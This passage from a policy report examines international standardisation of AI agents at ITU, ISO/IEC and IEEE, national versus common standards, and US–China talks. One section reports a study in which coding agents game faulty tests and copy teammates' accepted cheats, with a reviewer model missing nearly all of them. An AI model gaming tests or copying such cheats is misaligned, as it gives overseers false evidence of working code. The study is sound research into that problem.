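It is hard to say what the summit changed, because there is so little to measure against. ITU's experts had already discussed agent security at a workshop in July 2025, and by September SC 42, the AI subcommittee of ISO and IEC, had listed agents among its possible future subjects. The summit did not start the three bodies' work on agents, though it may have helped them coordinate.

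### Agents at ITU's security group

ITU's study groups write its recommendations and divide their work into numbered "Questions". Arnaud Taddei chairs Study Group 17, which deals with security. In ITU's *Why standards are key to agentic AI security and digital IDs*, he predicted a wave of agent-based products within a few months and warned that "we have absolutely no model to secure that in an interoperable manner." He compared the amount of work needed to that for Open Systems Interconnection (OSI).

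OSI's protocols lost to TCP/IP, but engineers still use its seven layers to describe networks that run on other protocols. Study Group 17 could be useful in the same way if it gave the makers of competing agent protocols a common description of identity and authority.

On 9 April 2026 the group created Question 16, on the security of AI and agents, and merged two older Questions that dealt with digital identity. At its June meeting it added 17 projects on agents to the eight it already had, according to ITU-T Study Group 17's *LS update of SG17 on Agentic AI* (2026). ("LS" is short for liaison statement, a formal letter from one standards body to another.)

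Six of the 25 projects concern identity. One would define what information an agent's identity contains and how to tie it to the agent's controller and underlying model. The link to the model could help with a weakness in the Chinese series, where an agent might keep the same identity code after its supplier replaces the model.

Most of the other projects concern security. One covers the threats an agent faces when it calls a tool or another agent, and would set out a standard workflow for the call. Others deal with the data that agents process, the cloud software that coordinates many agents, and agents in public health services. A technical report will examine the weaknesses of one agent framework, OpenClaw, which could change before the report is finished.

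Only two projects come close to addressing how well agents behave. One covers methods for evaluating an agent's security. The other covers controls for misaligned behaviour in systems of one or more agents, and draws on evidence from AI companies' reports about their own models. The group plans both as technical reports, which ITU classes as non-normative, so neither could require an agent to pass a test.

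The June meeting also covered subjects other than agents, such as a guide to authenticating livestock by biometrics. ITU's *Executive Summary* (2026) records 71 new projects out of 78 proposed. It lists this 91% acceptance rate among the group's achievements in quality, but the rate could also mean that the group rarely turns a proposal down. A stricter committee might have merged some of the agent projects, since two cover decentralised identity, in which no single registry controls the credentials, and several cover trust frameworks.

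### What the focus group may produce

In June, Study Group 17 also approved a Focus Group on Trust and Identity for Humans and Agentic AI (FG-TIDA). ITU (2026) announced the group at the AI for Good summit in Geneva on 9 July. Any interested expert can join. The table lists the main outputs planned in the group's terms of reference, using an agent that books flights as an example.

| Output | What it would cover | What it could mean for a flight booking |
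|---|---|---|
| Terms | Shared definitions for trust and identity | A phone maker and an airline would mean the same thing by "delegation" |
| Use cases | Technical needs in particular sectors, including payments | A list of what a bank must know before it accepts an agent's payment |
| Identity layers | How attestation, identification, authentication, authorisation, delegation and discovery fit together | The airline could check the agent's software, its operator and its permissions separately |
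| Delegation | The properties of a record that passes authority to an agent | The record could show the traveller, the price limit and an expiry time |
| Trust lifecycle | When to grant trust, re-evaluate it, reduce it or withdraw it | An agent that began to make odd bookings could lose the right to pay |
| Oversight triggers | Events that call for a person, rules for escalation and audit records | A fare above the limit would go to the traveller |
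| Metrics | Criteria and benchmarks for trustworthiness and interoperability | Airlines could compare two agents on the same measure |

Attestation here means proof of which software is running. Much of the detail, including the delegation record, comes from an annex with examples of what participants could propose, so the group may not produce all of it.

The trust lifecycle and the metrics would extend the group's work beyond identity. ITU lists safety among the qualities that the benchmarks could assess, and suggests a common format for evidence about an agent's behaviour. Other systems could then detect when an agent departs from its usual pattern. This would catch some stolen credentials and hijacked agents, but not an agent that has always booked one flight in 50 for the wrong day, because that error is part of its usual pattern.

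The focus group's terms of reference exclude agent protocols and AI governance. They also exclude national digital IDs, which ITU regards as a matter for each country. The group therefore cannot choose between MCP, A2A and China's AIP, decide which uses of agents governments should permit, or advise China on whether to make its identity code mandatory.

The focus group, FG-TIDA, can still harmonise what the messages mean. Suppose a Chinese phone assistant with a registered identity code contacts a European airline's agent, which publishes an A2A card. The two prove their identities in different ways. The focus group could specify that any delegation record must state who gave the authority, which agent received it, what the agent may do, how much it may spend and when the authority expires. Each system could carry these five facts in its own format, and software could translate between the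 formats. The airline would still have to decide whether to trust the Chinese registry. FG-TIDA can analyse the legal and technical conditions for cross-border trust, but only governments and companies can agree to accept one another's credentials.

The limits on the group's scope are less clear than they look. The annex lists a specification of the "components and protocols" that enforce trust decisions while an agent is running. The group may also study human oversight and accountability, which many people would count as parts of AI governance.

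### From a report to a recommendation

A focus group can include people from outside ITU's membership, and ITU reserves the approval of standards for its members. FG-TIDA's documents are therefore only proposals. To become a recommendation, one of them would have to go through these steps:

1. The focus group agrees on its documents by consensus and sends a final report to Study Group 17.
2. A member of the study group proposes a new project based on part of the report, and the study group decides whether to accept it.
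3. Editors draft the text, and members send in written contributions to change it.
4. When the text is mature, the study group starts either the traditional approval procedure or a faster alternative.
5. Under the traditional procedure, ITU consults its member states, and at least 70% of those that reply must agree to let the study group decide. At the meeting, no member state may oppose the text. The faster procedure has a four-week call for comments, and the text passes if nobody raises a substantive problem.
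6. ITU publishes the text as a voluntary recommendation.

Most of Question 16's planned recommendations will use the traditional procedure, which does not guarantee approval. At its June meeting, the study group approved ten recommendations this way but did not approve one on digital watermarking. Its most advanced text related to agents, a set of security requirements for AI systems in general, began the procedure at that meeting. The next full meeting is in January 2027.

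The full meetings are roughly six months apart, which limits how quickly the work can be approved. If the focus group took a year from its first meeting, and its text needed no further drafting, the study group could start approval in early 2028 and finish in the middle of that year, about 18 months after that first meeting. Study Group 17, the focus group's parent, has its own 25 projects and does not have to wait for the report, but it could then settle on different terms before the focus group finishes. The chairs of the two groups will resolve overlaps with existing ITU work case by case.

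ITU originally planned the focus group's first meeting for Paris in November 2026. Afero, an American company that joined the group, later gave the date as early December. ITU does not appear to have published any decisions from the meeting by then. The second meeting is due in Geneva on 19 January.

The group's leaders may help it deal with both sides. The chair, Debora Comparin, works for the French company Thales, and Amir Banifatemi joined her as co-chair at the launch. The study group's June record also lists Liangliang Zhang of Huawei as a vice-chair. Huawei has a stake in both China's agent series and A2A, so it has a commercial interest in making them compatible.

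### SC 42 and IEEE

SC 42 has moved more slowly on agents than ITU. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025) mentioned agents only as ideas for the future. The working group on data expected to look at data management for agents within 12 months, and the group on applications hoped to identify possible projects on agents within 36 months. The working group on computing methods put a "potential AGI related topic" at least five years away. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

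In June 2026, ISO's published project list still had no SC 42 title that mentioned agents, though it may have left out proposals that members were voting on. The projects in the table come closest. The list gives their stages but no target dates or proposers. Singapore is known to have proposed the project on generative AI.

| Number | Subject | Stage in mid-2026 | Possible use for agents |
|---|---|---|---|
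| ISO/IEC 42105 | Human oversight | Final draft | Deciding when a person should step in |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | System logging | Final draft | Reconstructing what an agent did |
| ISO/IEC 22989, Amendment 1 | Terms for generative AI | Enquiry vote closed | Updating the vocabulary |
| ISO/IEC 25589 | Human-machine teaming | New project | Dividing work between people and agents |
| ISO/IEC 25870 | Data for incident reports | New project | Comparing failures between suppliers |
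| ISO/IEC TS 25570 | Reliability assessment | Working draft | Estimating how often a system fails |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-7 | Red teaming | New project | Testing resistance to attack |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-8 | Quality of generative AI that turns text into text | New project | Testing an agent's written answers |
| ISO/IEC 26741 | Describing AI systems for conformity assessment | Proposal ballot closed in July | Fixing what a certificate covers |

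The projects on oversight and logging were close to publication, but the oversight project contains guidance and no requirements. The title of the generative AI project suggests that it would test a system's writing rather than its actions. An agent that made a booking for the wrong passenger could therefore pass such a test if it summarized the booking perfectly.

ISO/IEC 26741 may be useful because it could give laboratories a common way to describe the agent systems they test. Before a laboratory can certify an agent, it has to decide whether the certificate covers the model alone or also the tools, the permissions and the instructions from the company that runs the agent. In the 2025 joint tests, scores differed when testers changed several of these. A common description would show when two certificates cover different things, though it would not set a pass mark. If members accepted the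 proposal in the summer, the normal 36-month limit would bring it to the approval stage by about mid-2029.

SC 42's parent committee also gave agents little visible attention. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2025) announced reports on uncrewed systems, brain-inspired computing and virtual cities after its November meeting in Chengdu. After a May meeting in São Paulo, ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026) published highlights that included new coordination on the metaverse but no agent project. The committee also launched a survey on future work, which closed on 21 August, where members could have proposed work on agents.

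In 2005 IEEE took in an earlier agent standards body, the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents. Since 1996 the foundation had written specifications for how software agents exchange messages and find one another through a directory. A2A and the IETF's discovery group now address much the same problems. Researchers used the foundation's specifications, but few commercial products did, so early standards can fail just by arriving before there is a market for agents.

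IEEE 7001, a later standard, defines levels from 0 to 5 for how transparent an autonomous system is to groups such as users and accident investigators. A buyer could ask for an agent at a particular level, which is more specific than anything in ISO/IEC 42001. Transparency can help explain a wrong payment, but it does not make one less likely. IEEE's P3394 project also covers an interface for agents built on language models, a subject close to that of MCP.

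### How the bodies coordinate, and where they overlap

On 26 June, Study Group 17 sent a liaison statement asking the IETF's leaders to compare their work with the 25 agent projects and list the overlaps, because they know their organisation best. The study group also proposed a common identity stack for people and agents, and asked to present its work at the IETF's July meeting in Vienna. Asking the IETF to make the comparison was reasonable, but it left the hardest part of the work to volunteers who were still sorting out 32 drafts of their own. Recipients of liaison statements are not obliged to act on them.

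The study group approved a similar letter to the OpenID Foundation on 30 July, inviting it to join the focus group and asking for an answer by 30 September. ITU's public page for ITU-T Study Group 17's *LS on the SG17 Agentic AI security and trust standardization programme* (2026) lists only the outgoing letter. The two organisations already work together. In June the study group began approving two texts based on FAPI 2.0, the OpenID Foundation's rules for using OAuth in high-security settings such as banking. Adopting a finished specification is quicker than writing a new one, and companies that already use it would not have to change anything.

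X.509, the format for the digital certificates that browsers check before they show a padlock, is an even better precedent. ITU maintains it together with ISO and IEC, and the IETF specifies how to use it on the internet. FG-TIDA may study whether X.509 could be adapted for agents. A certificate could tie an agent to the company that operates it, but X.509 was designed for identities that last for months, not for brief, narrow permissions such as buying one ticket in the next five minutes.

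ISO, IEC and ITU also share monthly lists of newly proposed standards. In July, ISO (2026) said the purpose of the lists was collaboration. The next list (ISO, 2026) included ISO 26983, "Governance Framework for Managing Agent Trustworthiness", which came from the blockchain committee, TC 307, rather than SC 42. Members had until 30 October to vote on whether to start the project, which would reach the approval stage in about October 2029 on a 36-month timetable. The title does not make clear whether "agent" means an AI agent. If it does, the project could overlap with FG-TIDA and with Study Group 17's project on blockchain-based identity for agents.

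The lists give a title, a committee and a contact, but no summary of what each standard would cover. In August, ISO 26983, which concerns agents, appeared among proposals on stingless bee honey, aluminium cans and railway noise, and a search for "artificial intelligence" would not have found it.

ITU, ISO, IEC, IEEE and others also contribute to a standards database. Digital Watch's *High-level AI Standards panel* described it as newly launched ahead of the Seoul summit, with over 700 AI standards and technical reports. The database can help companies find published standards, but it is probably less useful for preventing duplication, which begins when committees choose their projects.

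| Subject | ITU | ISO and IEC | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms | FG-TIDA and an identity project | Amendments to ISO/IEC 22989 | China's policy on agents |
| Identity | Six projects | Possibly ISO 26983 | NIST, the IETF, China's series |
| Finding agents | FG-TIDA | No agent project found | The IETF, Part 5 of China's series |
| Calling tools | A security project | No agent project found | MCP, Part 7 of China's series |
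| Human oversight | FG-TIDA | ISO/IEC 42105 | A European draft for the AI Act |
| Testing | A technical report and FG-TIDA's metrics | ISO/IEC TS 42119-7 and 42119-8 | The government testing network |

Some of this overlap does no harm. A standard for securing tool calls could apply to MCP without competing with it, and separate teams may notice different attacks. Conflicting definitions are more of a problem, because every later document depends on them. If FG-TIDA and SC 42 define delegation differently, a company that wants to follow both will have to keep two sets of records or persuade an auditor that one set is enough.

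Two other United Nations forums could push the bodies towards common terms, though neither writes standards. In August 2025 the General Assembly created an independent scientific panel on AI, which reviews evidence without prescribing policy, and a global dialogue on AI governance, which covers topics including the compatibility of national approaches. Both follow from the 2024 Global Digital Compact, in which governments called on standards bodies to work together on AI standards that protect safety and human rights. The dialogue ran back to back with the 2026 AI for Good summit (IT Edge News, *AI beckons to everyone everywhere*, 2026), where many of the diplomats could also hear about FG-TIDA.

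### Broad membership and uneven participation

ITU has 194 member states and ISO has 170 national members, so almost any government can take part in their work. Even SC 42 has 75 national bodies, more than a third of them from developing countries. The government testing network and the foundation behind MCP and A2A are much less representative. A country that uses agents but does not build them has few places outside ITU and ISO to raise its concerns. One such concern is digital identity for displaced people, which FG-TIDA may study. Someone without national papers could find it hard to prove that an agent is acting for them, and a company selling software to large employers has little reason to solve that problem.

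But the countries that attend do not contribute equally. The study group's June meeting drew 410 participants from 54 countries, who submitted 221 written contributions. South Korea accounted for 78.3 and China for 72.6, together about 68% of the total. The United Kingdom accounted for 18.5 and the United States for one. The fractional counts presumably come from joint contributions.

These figures cover every security subject at a single meeting, so they do not show who wrote the texts on agents. Americans and American companies also have some influence through the group's officers. ITU (2026) lists Taddei as a strategist at the European arm of Broadcom, an American company, and Afero's Bret Jordan chairs one of the group's working parties. Still, the companies that created MCP and A2A, whose engineers know a great deal about how agents fail in use, seem to put their effort elsewhere. A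 single contribution also fits poorly with the US AI Action Plan's instruction that officials argue the American case in bodies such as ITU.

The Next Web's *UN's digital agency launches an initiative to make AI agents trustworthy* (2026) called a focus group "a slow instrument" and expected companies to set de facto standards before it finished. Companies have already done so for tool calls, but standards for delegation between organisations remain unsettled. FG-TIDA could still influence those standards by publishing a short list of required facts in 2027, before its final report.

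The Next Web also pointed out that ITU cannot enforce its standards. The IETF cannot either, but developers have a strong reason to follow its protocols because software that ignores them may fail to connect. An agent that ignores ITU's advice on when to involve a person will still connect and book flights, so that advice would need the backing of a law, a purchasing rule or a contract.

Under ITU's traditional procedure, a single member state can block a text. If the United States and China both let a requirement through, neither could easily dismiss it as the other's standard. But the rule also favours texts that require very little. A definition of delegation might pass easily, whereas a requirement to stop an agent within a minute of a complaint would impose costs on companies, and any government that wanted to protect its companies could block it.

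## Faster national standards or common international ones: the arguments in late 2026

A government that wants rules for agents soon can write its own, as China has, or wait for an international body in which dozens of other countries have a say. The better choice depends on the kind of rule. Countries have good reasons to agree on how agents exchange messages, even if each prefers its own format. They have weaker reasons to agree on how safe an agent must be, because a country that demands more of its companies bears the whole burden and gets only part of the benefit.

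### Why an agreed protocol does not make agents safer

*Standards for AI Governance* (Cihon, 2019) divides standards by what makes people follow them. A "network" standard such as Wi-Fi becomes more useful as others adopt it, so countries may fight over which standard to choose, as they did over WAPI, but have little reason to leave it afterwards. An "enforced" standard, like a pollution rule, imposes costs on a company mainly to protect other people, so somebody has to check compliance and give the company an incentive to comply.

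Suppose two countries are each deciding whether to require that agents pass a test of how well they resist planted instructions. A country's companies lose 3 points if it adopts the requirement. The requirement prevents 4 points of harm, 2 at home and 2 abroad, because hijacked agents also send fraudulent orders to foreign banks. Country 1's result comes first in each cell.

| | Country 2 requires the test | Country 2 does not |
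|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 requires the test** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **Country 1 does not** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

If Country 2 requires the test, Country 1 gets 1 by requiring it too and 2 by doing nothing. If Country 2 does not, Country 1 loses a point by requiring it alone. Country 1 does better by doing nothing in both cases, and so does Country 2. They end up with 0 each, although both would prefer the 1 they would each get if both required the test.

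If the two countries agree on a protocol worth 4 points to each, every figure in the table rises by 4. The differences between the figures stay the same, so both countries still wait. The protocol could even make acting alone less attractive, if it brings more business across the border and a larger share of the harm moves abroad with it.

A country will act alone if the benefit at home exceeds the cost, which in this example means it must keep more than three-quarters of the benefit. That is plausible for wrong bookings if the supplier's customers live in the same country, since they bear most of the harm. It is less plausible for a country that exports most of its agents.

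Trade restrictions can change the result. If Country 1 requires the test and bars foreign agents that have not passed it, Country 2 loses 1.5 points by holding out. Holding out is then worth only 0.5 to Country 2, while joining is worth 1, so it joins. Country 1 can therefore move first and end up with 1 instead of 0, as long as the ban does it little harm and Country 2 expects the ban to last. A common protocol could help by carrying proof that an agent has passed, but a government or a large customer would still have to demand that proof.

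### What the agent standards cover

Cihon found in 2019 that ISO was working mainly on standards for market efficiency and IEEE on ethics. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) repeated this finding and added that people who call for safety standards often don't make clear which type they mean. Since then, work on agents has concentrated on identity and security. The table lists the main standards, drafts and plans.

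| Standard or draft | Identity | Authorisation | Interoperability | Security | Testing of behaviour | Human oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | Client software only | Optional | Yes | Partly | No | Recommended |
| A2A | Agent card, signature optional | Left to each agent | Yes | Partly | No | A task can pause for approval |
| NIST's drafts and plans | Yes | Yes | Through existing standards | Yes | Security tests intended | Informal advice |
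| China's GB/Z 185 series | Yes | Partly | Yes | Separate standard due in 2027 | No | No |
| ITU's agent work | Planned | Planned | Shared terms planned | Planned | Capability standard; reports on behaviour planned | Planned |
| ISO and IEC | Possibly one proposal | None found | None found | General rules | Drafts for AI in general | Guidance close to publication |
| European standards for AI | Not for agents | Minimum permissions | No | Yes | In development | In development |
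| Singapore's framework | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Advice, no pass mark | Yes |

None of these sets a maximum failure rate. A company could follow everything in the first two columns and know exactly which agent made a payment, for whom and with what permission, and still not know how often that agent pays the wrong person.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

An agent can also pick up bad behaviour from other agents with valid credentials. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) described 17 experiments in which about 20,000 agents worked on programming problems. Each problem came with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade code written only to pass the test, so an honest agent had to either submit correct code and fail or report the fault.

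When agents running one OpenAI model worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of the code teammates had submitted and whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of agents cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code that passed the visible tests would be accepted.

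Cheating spread among agents even when a reviewer caught it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record, nearly always labelled "rejected", 59 also cheated.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater. Each agent could see the unlabelled code of six neighbours. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. The share was 44% among agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% among the rest.

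Each of these agents could have held a Chinese identity code, a signed A2A card and a token limited to its own task. The cheats came from legitimate teammates through a channel the agents were supposed to use. Good identity records would help an investigator find the first cheat, and a registry could lock the agent that wrote it, but the other agents would keep running and could still see that cheat.

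Warnings from honest agents worked better. In one experiment with a single cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody objected, 12 did so after one warning and 2 after a second. Warnings were much less effective once the system had accepted the cheat, with 82% of agents still cheating after one warning. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid cautioned that the models' ranking may depend on the setting, since another study found an earlier Claude model copying cheats far more often than an OpenAI one.

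An airline cannot use the study to predict how its booking agents would behave, because every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

Even so, the results matter for test design. A laboratory that tested the OpenAI model alone would report a 7% cheating rate, which would badly mislead a customer who planned to run it in a team. Vaid recommended letting agents see one another's graded work during evaluations. A standard for such a test would have to specify what the shared record contains and which other agents take part. The standard would also face the free-rider problem, because a country that kept agents that cheat in teams off the market would also be protecting foreign companies whose agents would otherwise work with them.

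### What a country gains by moving first

Waiting for a better standard leaves people with none in the meantime. Suppose a national standard takes 12 months to write and prevents 30% of costly agent errors, while a common international one takes 42 months and prevents 60%. The table shows the share of all errors that each policy would prevent over five years, if errors occur at a steady rate.

| Policy | Calculation | Errors prevented in five years |
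|---|---|---|
| Wait for the common standard | 18 months at 60% | 18% |
| Keep the national standard | 48 months at 30% | 24% |
| Start with the national one, then switch | 30 months at 30%, 18 months at 60% | 33% |

For the first six years, even a country that could never replace its own standard would be ahead of one that waited. The calculation somewhat overstates the advantage of the early standard, because agents are spreading and later years will probably see more errors than earlier ones. But a gap of about 30 months is realistic if China's ten months and ISO's three and a half years are any guide.

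The last row depends on being able to switch standards, and a poor early standard can be hard to remove. This danger is greater for identifiers and protocols than for tests. If phone makers, banks and airlines all build one form of identity code into their systems, replacing it means changing all those systems, whereas a laboratory can replace an outdated test without changes to the airline's systems. It would therefore make sense for governments to move quickly on tests and slowly on mandatory identifiers. So far, though, China and NIST have both done more on identity than on tests of behaviour.

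Different national standards can also serve as experiments. China wants a registry that issues a code to each agent, while NIST prefers to extend the login standards that companies already use. A comparison in a few years should show which approach stops more fraud and how quickly each can cut off a stolen identity, but only if both countries publish their failures and count them in the same way. Neither has published such figures yet.

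Some rules should be set nationally in any case. China's policy, in Geopolitechs' translation, tells developers to prevent emotional dependence on agents among minors and the elderly and to keep agents' behaviour in line with "mainstream societal values". Few other governments would accept the second requirement in an international standard. Pass rates in the government institutes' joint exercise also varied with the language, which is another reason to test locally. But an agent that obeys instructions hidden in a receipt is faulty under any country's law, so local differences do not justify separate national methods for every test.

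A country that moves early may also gain bargaining power, because a committee will find it hard to ignore a protocol that millions of products already use. SESEC expects China to propose its protocols abroad, which would give it this advantage but would not by itself make agents safer. If the United States and China both seek this advantage, more companies in each country will stand to lose from a compromise.

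### What common rules would add

Cihon's case for international standards began with a fear of a race to the bottom, in which countries compete for AI companies by regulating them lightly. A common standard would reduce the reward for doing so. It could also build trust, because a laboratory that publicly commits to a standard shows its rivals something about how it works without revealing its research. In *Using International Standards as an Agile Tool for Governance*, Cihon (2019) called standards a first step towards guardrails in the competition over AI.

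The evidence for such a race is mixed. The Trump administration has told NIST's centre to guard American companies against burdensome foreign rules, which comes close to what Cihon feared. The European Union postponed its rules for high-risk systems, though late standards are one of the reasons given in the law. China is preparing a mandatory security standard for agents.

A common standard can also be weak, particularly where one member state can block a text, as under ITU's traditional procedure. Countries would then weaken the rules in committee instead of at home.

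Cihon's example of an enforced standard, ISO 14001 on environmental management, had spread to 171 countries by 2017, with more than 360,000 certificates. Companies sometimes paid over $100,000 per site to get one, because certification improved their standing with regulators. The standard improved practices at firms that would not otherwise have stood out on the environment, but Cihon acknowledged that it had not solved the larger environmental problems. As with ISO/IEC 42001, certification covers how a company manages itself, and the company sets its own targets.

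Cihon also predicted that standards would spread less easily the further they were from an ordinary sale. Agent standards fit this prediction well. A bank wants to know whose agent is calling before it accepts a payment, so it has a direct reason to demand an identity standard. Customers don't ask whether a supplier's coding agents copy one another's cheats, so they put no similar pressure on suppliers to adopt a standard that prevents this.

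It is easier to show that common standards would lower compliance costs. Testing an agent against a limit of one serious error in 1,000 bookings takes about 3,000 runs. If ten countries each require their own version of the test, the supplier needs about 30,000 runs and must repeat them whenever it replaces the model. A large company could afford this more easily than a small one, so separate tests would also favour the companies that already lead the market. A common test would not eliminate all the extra runs, because some would still have to be in different languages.

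Common standards would also help agents that work across borders. A phone assistant in China might book with a European airline's agent and pay through an American card network. Even if each company followed its own country's rules on approval and record-keeping, there might be no complete record of what the traveller had agreed to. Software can translate between message formats, but it cannot restore details that were never recorded, such as a spending limit. Geopolitechs warned that wholly incompatible American and Chinese systems for agents could fragment AI much as national barriers have fragmented the internet.

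*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020) went further than Cihon and proposed a new international agency that could help create uniform standards. Cihon preferred existing bodies because they already know how to reach agreement among experts, and because governments can give their standards legal force. For example, the main treaty on safety at sea refers to ISO product standards. Work on agent standards has so far taken place in existing bodies, as Cihon preferred, though ITU has a larger role than Cihon's analysis would suggest. Cihon left ITU out because its scope had been narrow, but it now has more visible projects on agents than the ISO and IEC committee on AI.

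Cihon saw experts' influence in these committees as a strength and urged the leading AI laboratories, then largely absent, to join. This is reasonable advice, because their engineers know how agents fail. But a committee full of people whose companies sell agents will probably do more to open markets than to publish failure rates. National standards have the same problem, because companies also play a large part in the Chinese and American work. It would help if standards bodies paid for consumer groups and academics to attend, and if the people who set a pass mark did not work for companies whose products have to meet it.

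Common standards also make it cheaper to sell agents everywhere, which may speed up the race that worried Cihon. Cihon argued that safety standards with real enforcement would offset this, but agents got interoperability standards first and that enforcement is still missing.

### Mutual recognition and mappings

Countries could keep their own rules and still accept one another's certificates, an approach called mutual recognition. Some 30 countries, including the United States, already do this for the security of IT products under an arrangement called Common Criteria, mostly at the lower levels of assurance. China is not a member. Its policy on agents calls for mutual recognition of test results and certificates but does not specify whether foreign laboratories would be included.

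For agents, mutual recognition would be premature, because two institutes can still score the same agent very differently. Suppliers could also try several laboratories and show customers only the best result. If an agent is slightly too unreliable to deserve a certificate but has a 20% chance of passing any one laboratory's test by luck, its chance of passing at least one of ten is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. Laboratories could prevent this by registering every test before it starts and publishing all the results.

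Once the tests are comparable, mutual recognition could reduce free-riding as well as cost. A group of countries could accept certificates only from members that make the test mandatory for their own companies. A country that stayed outside the group would then lose some trade, like the 1.5 points in the example.

Published mappings are much easier to produce. A mapping is a table that shows which clauses of one standard correspond to which clauses of another, and no committee has to vote on it. A small company can use one to avoid doing the same work twice. NIST and Singapore's regulator published one in 2023 for their frameworks on AI in general, and the BSI comparison of ISO/IEC 42001 with the AI Act is similar. Brookings' *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* describes tools meant to make AI governance as a whole more coherent.

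A mapping between two standards cannot supply what both lack. An airline could use one to see that an A2A agent card corresponds roughly to the Chinese agent description, but neither includes a record of the traveller's price limit. Standards can also use the same word differently, as ISO's management standards and the AI Act do with "risk". Mappings also need updating, because protocols such as MCP change every few months. Connecting each of the eight rows in the coverage table to every other would take 28 mappings, while connecting all eight to one shared text would take eight.

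### A small core, and rules that expire

That shared text could be a small common core, to which each country adds its own requirements. Geopolitechs thought the United States and China would need at least some basic agreement on safety protocols, logs, permissions and risk controls, even if they never shared a full set of standards. In practice a core might contain these items:

- a delegation record like the one that ITU's focus group may define
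- a format for logs that lets an investigator follow one request through several companies
- a way to tell every agent in a chain to stop
- a description of exactly which model, tools and permissions a laboratory tested
- one method for measuring how often an agent obeys planted instructions

Each country would still set its own pass mark. China could also require its identity code, and the European Union could add duties for agents that screen job applicants.

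Cihon pointed to a precedent for starting small. Countries first agreed on the Vienna Convention, a framework for protecting the ozone layer, and later adopted and enforced the Montreal Protocol. Shared measurement can help countries agree on limits because it shows who is causing the harm. But it does not guarantee that they will agree, and a government could treat the core as sufficient. National additions can also serve as trade barriers, and WTO law would be of limited help where agents are sold as services.

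Specifications with a fixed end date would address a different problem, getting stuck with a bad early choice. An end date shifts the burden of persuading the committee from critics who want to change a published standard to supporters who want to keep it. ISO's lighter type of specification already lapses after six years at most, but that is far too long for a test of agents, given how much the tasks they can complete grow in a single year.

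A one-year limit would cause problems because committees miss deadlines, as the European standards show. If a test expired before its replacement was ready, buyers would have no current test to rely on, and letting the old one continue would make the end date mean little. One solution is to stop laboratories from issuing new certificates under the old test but keep existing ones valid for another six months, marked with the test's edition. Frequent changes would also be expensive for small suppliers. It would be better to apply short limits only to tests and attack lists, and to let definitions and log formats last longer because many other systems will depend on them.

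### What the United States and China put in writing

A common core would need at least the consent of the United States and China, which both want to lead. Their presidents met three times in 2026. Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, reported that their May talks in Beijing on AI guardrails ended with nothing signed.

The next meeting, in Washington from 23 to 25 September, produced written results. According to the Chinese list in China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the two sides agreed to set up an "AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, hold the next exchange in November, and open a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The American fact sheet, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), contained the same items but called the dialogue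 the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". The White House said the leaders had also agreed to use the new term. The Chinese list does not include this agreement and uses "AI" throughout.

Neither government mentions technical standards in its passage on the dialogue. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel and what each side would tell the other. Analysts cited in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* still thought the steps were important because they created working groups that could keep disputes from escalating.

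Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they had agreed on "minimum guardrails" and discussed superintelligence without defining it. The United States had tightened its restrictions on AI chips shortly before the meeting, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that the dispute over chips and export controls remained unresolved.

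US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a more specific commitment after returning from Shenzhen. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how this would work. "Involved" could mean that an officer approves every strike, or only that an officer once approved the rules under which the system selects targets.

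The incident channel is the part of these talks closest to standards for agents. Suppose an agent with a Chinese identity code starts sending fraudulent payment orders to an American bank. The US government would want to know whose agent it is, whether anyone can stop it and which other systems it has reached. Officials could answer faster if both countries had already agreed on what counts as an incident and which facts a report must contain. The countries would not have to agree on a failure rate, a protocol or even a name for the technology. An ISO and IEC project on data for incident reports might supply the format, but neither government has said it will use it.
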